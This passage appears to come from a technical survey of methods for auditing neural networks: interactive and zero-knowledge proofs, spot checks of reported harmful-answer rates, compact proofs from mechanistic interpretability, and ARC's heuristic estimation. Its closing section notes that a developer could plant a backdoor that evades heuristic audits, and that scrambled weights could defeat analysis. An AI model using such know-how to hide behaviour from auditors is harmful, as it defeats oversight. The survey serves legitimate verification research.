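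*The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* (Thaler, 2017) describes a version of the GKR protocol in which the developer's time is nearly proportional to the number of gates, S. The auditor's time is proportional to n + d log S, for n input values and depth d. For a billion gates, 1,000 input values and a depth of 100, the auditor needs about 4,000 steps, ignoring constants. Thaler explains that the auditor can check such a circuit without looking at every gate because a short rule describes its wiring.

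Trained networks often have regular wiring too, but no short rule gives their weights. The weights therefore count as part of the input, and the auditor needs every one of them in the last step. For one run of a fully connected network, a proof saves the auditor very little work, because the run itself uses each weight only once. The saving is much larger when the same weights process many inputs. To check the answers to 10,000 test questions, the auditor goes through the weights once instead of 10,000 times. The developer could also prove a result about 2ⁿ copies of the network, one for each input, and so extend the exact count to networks with many layers, but this would still take the developer exponential time.

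The auditor needs hardly any memory for the weights. The calculation in the last step depends only on the weights and on random numbers that the auditor chooses. An auditor with brief access to the weights could therefore choose these numbers in advance, read the weights once and keep only the result. The result can be used for only one proof, because the developer learns the random numbers during the proof.

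### Proofs of proximity

An auditor can read less than the whole network by accepting a weaker guarantee. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013), in *Interactive proofs of proximity*, study proofs in which the verifier reads only some positions of a long input. Like the sampling tester, the verifier only has to reject inputs that are far from having the property. *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) justifies ignoring near misses on the grounds that a verifier who can't read the whole input can't detect small deviations.

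If a sufficiently shallow circuit can decide a property, the protocol of Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson lets an auditor check it with only about √N lookups in an input of length N, and about as much communication with the developer. For a list of 7 billion weights, that is roughly 84,000 lookups, ignoring smaller factors. A shallow enough circuit can decide whether a network scores at least 90% on a fixed test set, as long as the network is not too deep. It probably can't decide whether the network never outputs 1, because that would make an NP-hard problem easy.

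If distance is measured in the usual way, as the share of positions that differ, the guarantee may not rule out any network. As in gate sampling, a single allowance for all the weights could be large enough to set every output weight to 0, and every network would then count as close to one that never outputs 1. An auditor could avoid this by treating the list of weights as if it contained each output weight many times.

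The developer could also supply the weights in a redundant code like the one above. Two networks that differ in one weight then differ in a large share of the coded positions, so a valid proof of proximity also covers small violations. But the auditor must know that the coded weights belong to the deployed network, and checking this directly requires reading the whole network.

A written proof can replace the conversation. *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) describes such proofs that a known circuit C outputs 1 on a string w. An auditor could let w be the weights and C the test the weights must pass, then read a few positions of w and of the proof. The probability of catching a violation in one attempt is proportional to the distance between w and the nearest string that passes, so for small distances the auditor must repeat the check many times. Gur and Rothblum show that written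 proofs of proximity can be exponentially more powerful than testing without a proof. For some properties, though, even a proof as long as the input hardly reduces the number of lookups.

### Checking a reported score

An auditor who can run the network may not need to read any weights to check a claim about its average behaviour. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), Couteau, Melissaris and Paris study how a developer can do most of the runs. Their simplest protocol is a spot check. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a model gives harmful answers to 3% of questions, with a margin of error of about two percentage points:

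1. After the developer has fixed the model, the auditor draws 18,445 random questions. By Hoeffding's bound, the rate on these questions is within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence.
2. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports which answers are harmful.
3. The auditor repeats 299 of the runs, chosen at random. If the reported rate is off by one percentage point or more, at least 1% of the individual reports must be false, and the auditor finds one of them with a probability of at least 95%.

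For a margin g, the developer needs on the order of 1/g² runs and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be much lower. If the questions come from real users, the auditor must still collect about 1/g² of them. If a public program generates the questions, the auditor needs only a short random seed, for example from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then reuse the developer's work, but the result applies to real use only if the generated questions resemble real ones.

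The protocol is less helpful when people judge the answers. Couteau and colleagues allow for disagreement between the developer's judges and the auditor's, but only if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. If the judges disagree on 5% of answers, the margin must exceed ten percentage points, which is more than three times the 3% rate in the example.

### Commitments and hidden weights

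A commitment lets a developer fix the weights without showing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. The developer hashes small blocks of weights, then hashes the results in pairs until a single string is left, and publishes that string. To reveal one block later, the developer sends it with the hashes needed to recompute the published string. For 2⁴⁰ blocks (about a trillion), that takes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. The developer can't change any weight after publishing the string without the auditor noticing.

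The developer can commit to a probabilistically checkable proof in the same way, then use the hash instead of the auditor's random choices to determine which positions to reveal. The result is a short proof that anybody can check at any time. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true, so the auditor reads no weights. However, the guarantee becomes computational, meaning that it holds only against developers who lack the computing power to break the cryptography, whereas sum-check holds against any developer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains this distinction.

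*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAUDIT, an early system of this kind. The developer commits to the training data and weights and proves that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

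The auditor's part was cheap. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, and a proof for one training step of an image classifier took up about 9 kilobytes. The developer needed between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds to produce that proof for a single image, depending on the numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits:

- It cost $0.42 to estimate how highly a film recommender ranked a given film to within 5 percentage points, and $10.59 to within 1 point.
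- It cost $108 to check about a thousand training images for similarity to a copyright holder's work.
- It cost $8,456 to show how changing the recommender's training would affect its recommendations, because the developer had to prove two training runs.

ZKAUDIT can't detect tampering with the training data before the commitment. It also reveals the architecture, which a developer may want to keep secret.

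Because the auditor may request any calculation, this kind of proof could also establish the structural assumptions that an auditor could otherwise check only by reading every weight. A developer could prove, for example, that the absolute values of certain output weights add up to at most 1.2, or that 99.9% of a layer's weights are 0. The auditor would not read any weights, although the developer's computer would still have to read them all.

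### Costs for language models

More recent systems, such as zkLLM, can prove that a language model computed an output correctly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof for Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and that checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for a trillion-weight model that used all its weights would take about 15 hours to produce.

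The same work proposes a much faster method. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path of neurons. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, though the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. The guarantee is also weaker, because a false value outside the path can escape notice.

Other groups are working to reduce the computing resources that full proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) proves layer by layer that a language model's computation was done correctly, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models.

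Zero-knowledge proofs take long enough to generate that it is worth combining them with spot checks. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example can't run the model, and each answer needs one proof, generated at zkLLM's speed for Llama-2-7B. Proving all 18,445 answers one after another would take 83 days. If the developer first commits to the answers and the auditor then chooses 299 of them to be proved, the proofs take about 32 hours.

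### What the developer must know first

A cryptographic proof shows that the developer carried out a computation correctly. The cost of a claim therefore depends on the computation behind it:

| Claim about the committed network | What the developer has to compute |
|---|---|
| It gave this output on this input | One run |
| It scores 90% on this test set | One run per question |
| It fails on at most 1% of questions of a certain kind | Runs on a random sample drawn after the commitment |
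| It never outputs 1 | A proof that covers every input, or up to 2ⁿ runs |

A proof about one output is useful when a developer might deploy a different model from the one the auditor examined, because it shows the customer that the committed model produced that output. It doesn't show whether the output is good. Similarly, *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that proving a company trained a model as promised doesn't prove that the model is good, because the data may have been skewed or the training may have gone badly.

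Claims that something never happens are also harder to prove when the evidence includes human judgments. Chen and colleagues consider computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert, whose answers nobody can derive mathematically. If the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers are wrong, the auditor needs to check only about 1/ε of them. This could work for the claim that fewer than 2% of 10,000 conversations were harmful, if the measured rate is well below 2%, but not for the claim that none was harmful, because one wrong judgment could reverse the result.

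The developer may not have a proof of a claim about all inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that some networks that never output 1 have no short proof of this fact. If the developer finds a proof, perhaps by using verification software or analysing the network's mechanism, they can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a proof-checking program accepted it. The auditor could then confirm this quickly without reading any weights.

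## Proofs and estimates built from a network's mechanism

Running a network on every input proves how it behaves on all of them, but this proof is usually too long to carry out. Someone who understands how the network works may be able to prove the same claim, or a slightly weaker one, in far fewer steps. The length of the best proof they can find therefore gives some measure of how much of the network's structure they understand.

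### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers. Each has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, and must output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

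Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that reads the weights and computes a number with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular transformer then proves a bound for that transformer. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

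They also worked out how the transformers find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 23, the number 40 gets over a billion times as much attention as 23, so the transformer outputs 40.

The proofs use this mechanism to different degrees:

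- The brute-force proof ignores the mechanism and runs the transformer on every sequence.
- The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head averages what it copies. To show that the transformer is right on 12, 40, 7, 23, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 40, 12, 23 and 7, 40, 7, 23. These contain at most three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power or more.
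- The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They look at two at a time and assume the worst about the rest. This only works because the attention depends mainly on the size of each number.
- The quadratic proof also replaces some of the matrix multiplications with cheap approximations.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Unexplained dimensions |
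|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Quadratic | 2.1 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

(Gross and colleagues rounded the operations and dimensions to powers of two. The quadratic proof's advantage would appear only in larger models.)

The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the transformer's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. For brute force, this is the full table of outputs, with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Reducing the operations by a further factor of 16 lowers accuracy by another 25 points.

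All the proofs that use the mechanism require reading every weight, but they save computing time. Their bounds are certain. However, they bound average accuracy, so even the cubic proof doesn't rule out errors by the transformer on up to 4.7% of sequences. An auditor who tested 299 random sequences would most likely see no errors and could then claim an accuracy above 99%, though only with 95% confidence.

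### Where the slack comes from

The transformers are nearly perfect, so almost all of the gap between 70% and 100% comes from the proof. One cause is that the proof combines worst cases that never occur together. Suppose the transformer's margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number in the sequence. For some sequences the first term is 10 and the second is 0, and for the others the first is 0 and the second is 10. The margin is always 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each term separately gets 0 for both, so it can't guarantee a margin above 0.

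Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the second term into its average for each largest number and the deviation from that average. They added the average to the first term before looking for the minimum. In the example, this recovers the full margin of 10. In the sub-cubic proof, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without noticeably increasing the number of operations.

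The other cause is small errors that accumulate. The matrix that determines the attention is the product of four smaller matrices, and almost all of it is one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can save time by keeping only the main pattern in each of the four matrices and bounding the rest. The true error of this shortcut is small, but the proof has to allow for the omitted parts combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

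If you add 10,000 errors of +0.01 or −0.01 with unrelated signs, the total is typically about 1. If all the signs agree, it is 100. To bound the total near 1, a proof must show that the errors mostly cancel, which may require adding them all up. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the total error stays small.

Narrow margins make this worse. On the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, about 53% of the transformer's attention goes to 40 and 47% to the three 39s together, so a modest error bound is enough to prevent the proof from counting the sequence as correct.

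### Proofs as a test of explanations

A better explanation should give a better bound for the same amount of work. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this among their 151 transformers. Proofs based on a single attention pattern could guarantee higher accuracy for models whose attention matrices were closer to that pattern.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the same test to rival explanations of networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, for example to work out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. The paper turns each explanation into a proof of accuracy, and its own explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds than those from earlier research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations more generally, because they measure both accuracy and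 simplicity.

Extending the method to larger models is harder. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how it could work in principle for models analysed with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in several layers with one shared list of features. The proof would bound the difference between this description and the real activations, layer by layer. Each layer's bound is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the current layer's Lipschitz constant, plus a new error from the current layer's features. As with bounded influence, the guarantee may become useless in a deep network.

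### The objection to proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks this difficulty is fundamental. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper by Gross and colleagues, calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being certified. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof needs a worst-case bound on all of these terms.

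They add that proving something lacks structure is generally hard. Nearly every mathematician expects a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be 0s, because nothing suggests a pattern, but nobody has proved it. The same problem arises in neural networks. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier responds to curves and passes its signal to a later neuron. To prove that the later neuron also responds to curves, you would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal.

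The center's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which yields a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. The guess may change if someone points out more structure. In the original three-input network, the gate h₁ responds to (0, 0, 1), so a heuristic explanation that mentions only h₁ would yield an estimate of 1 for the network's output on that input. Pointing out h₂ changes the estimate to 0.

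Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the center, wrote a heuristic explanation for one of the transformers that find the largest number. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to the Alignment Research Center, the resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are. But they are not guaranteed lower bounds, so the true accuracy could be lower than estimated.

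### Counting surprise in bits

A heuristic explanation needs its own measure of quality, since it doesn't prove a bound. The center's researchers propose surprise accounting, which adds two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first quantity, which corresponds to the length of a proof, counts how many things in the network had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second, which corresponds to the looseness of a bound, measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem if you knew only the explanation. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

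Their example is a circuit with eight inputs. Its top half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half is another such tree on the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two. The circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. There are several ways to explain this:

1. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits.
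2. The final gate is an OR, and an OR gate outputs 1 on three-quarters of random inputs. Noticing that it isn't an AND costs 1 bit. Each output of 1 then has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. In the first layer, a wire in the top half has a NOT exactly when its counterpart in the bottom half doesn't, and in later layers the two always match. This makes the halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that the final gate outputs 1 rises to 0.78125. The pattern covers 15 pairs of wires, which costs 15 more bits, so the total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
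4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This covers seven pairs of gates and costs 7 more bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, so one of them always outputs 1. No surprise is left, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The simplest version of the last pattern is the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ or not x₂)", which always outputs 1 because its second half is the negation of its first.

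Only the last explanation is a proof. The third is barely better than the second on its own, but it makes the fourth possible. The 23 bits mean that gates chosen at random would show this pattern about once in 8.4 million attempts. Noticing the pattern requires looking at every gate, but using it takes 23 comparisons instead of 256 runs. With 100 inputs, the same kind of pattern would take 299 comparisons instead of about 10³⁰ runs.

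Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have not settled what makes a heuristic estimate correct. Their *Research update* describes an attempt to formalize the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. They ran into barriers even with small, simple sets of arguments, so they rejected that formalization and left open which one is right.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal: to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this might be possible. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If you know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, you can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. You need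 about three million runs to estimate the three probabilities. Without this knowledge, you would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single catastrophe.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that something similar is always possible. Take any network architecture. The principle claims that there is an estimation method for it such that every network with that architecture has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of its list of weights, with which the method does the following for any tolerance ε:

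- It takes no more computing time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it works from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

If ε = 0.01, the method has to match 10,000 random runs. In the full statement, the network also takes a context as input, and the estimates must be good on average over random contexts, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

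Nobody has formally defined "mechanistic", but the center's researchers illustrate the idea with an example. A network has 20 binary inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. Tests of 100 input combinations all give 1. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would change the estimate only for the 100 combinations tested, out of about a million, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network really does output 1 almost everywhere, the researchers believe there must be a reason, and that the explanation has to include it.

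That explanation may be hard to find, so a second version of the principle assumes that another algorithm can build it while monitoring the network's training, in about the time the training takes. This would perhaps double the compute needed to train a model.

An auditor may have trouble using such an explanation. The center's researchers don't require explanations to be checkable, because some facts about a network may have no short proof, such as the fact that its developer picked the unluckiest of many random candidates. They say that requiring checkable explanations would mean multiplying the allowed computing time by the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that could mean 7 billion times as much computing.

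### Results for random networks

The first results were for problems simpler than neural networks. In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center reported mechanistic methods that compete with sampling at estimating quantities such as how often a random logical formula is true. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general approach to such problems.

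Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then turned to fully connected networks with random weights (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). The inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the task is to estimate the average of each output. Their method doesn't run the network at all:

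1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
2. Use the first layer's weights to calculate the average of each neuron's incoming sum and how the sums of different neurons vary together.
3. Calculate how the ReLU changes these numbers. If a sum follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, for instance, its average after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.
4. Repeat this for each layer until the output.

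Averages and covariances describe a bell curve completely, but the sums in later layers only approximately follow one. For more precision, the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how groups of three or more neurons depart from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a random network with n neurons in each layer, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, their best method achieves a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for random sampling. The theorem applies when ε² is at most about 1/n² and the activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. They tested ReLU networks experimentally.

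The largest networks in these experiments had 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, such a network has about 330,000 weights. To find the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network about 17 billion times. They then compared the squared errors of their method and of random sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
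|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once the method tracks cumulants of order 4 |

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized it for the hardware. The theory predicts that it would beat sampling again at eight layers if the network were wide enough.

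The method does best on rare events, which matter most to an auditor. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it outputs 1. Using as much compute as 5,695 random runs, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many random runs would most likely not produce the event even once.

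An auditor still couldn't certify a particular network this way. The small error is an average over randomly drawn weights, so the estimate for any one network could be badly wrong. Random testing needs more runs, but its guarantee holds for any network fixed in advance.

### What remains conjecture for trained networks

This method doesn't track the structure that a network gains through training. In a trained network, a few higher-order cumulants may matter more than all the lower-order ones, and the method would need information about which to include. Wu and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used their estimates to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer applied once the network was partly trained.

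The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. The explanation supplies some of the numbers the estimate needs, but the researchers had found an efficient way to add them all up only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input.

Deep random networks are also unsolved. The Alignment Research Center is running a contest to find better methods for random networks, together with AIcrowd, a company that organizes machine-learning competitions. The prize pool is at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

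In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that they don't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He adds that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless, which is the main reason the center wants to observe the training.

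The methods differ in what they read, what they save and how certain the result is:

| Method | Reads | Saves | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | Every weight | Most of the time needed to try all inputs | Complete, but the bound may be loose |
| Heuristic explanation | Usually every weight | The work of bounding incidental interactions | A best guess, which may change |
| Estimate for random networks | Every weight | All runs, and computing time if the network is wide and shallow | Small error on average over random weights |
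| Random runs | No weights | Nearly all runs, if some failures are tolerable | A stated confidence for any fixed network |

### The case for proofs

Defenders of formal proof have a good answer to some of these objections. A compact proof based on a wrong explanation still gives a true bound, though a low one, because the mathematical argument holds for all possible weights. A heuristic estimate based on a wrong explanation can be too high or too low, and nothing in the result shows the error.

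This matters most when the developer has something to hide. A developer who plants a backdoor creates structure that an auditor would miss by assuming there is none unless someone points it out. That assumption is reasonable for the digits of π, which nobody chose. Watching the training might expose the backdoor, but an outside auditor would have to be present throughout or rely on the developer's records, perhaps with a cryptographic proof that they are genuine.

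Heuristic estimates are also hard to test where they would be most useful. Wu and colleagues could check theirs against 17 billion runs, but no feasible number of runs can confirm an estimate that a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The auditor has to trust the reasoning behind such an estimate, whereas a proof doesn't need to be confirmed by runs.

The slack in compact proofs is already a serious problem in models with only a few thousand weights. Better explanations have tightened the bounds, and developers could perhaps train networks in which errors accumulate less, but nobody has shown that either would be enough for a large language model. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace some of the worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. That would make the numbers more realistic, but an auditor who doesn't trust the developer would lose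 the main advantage of a proof.
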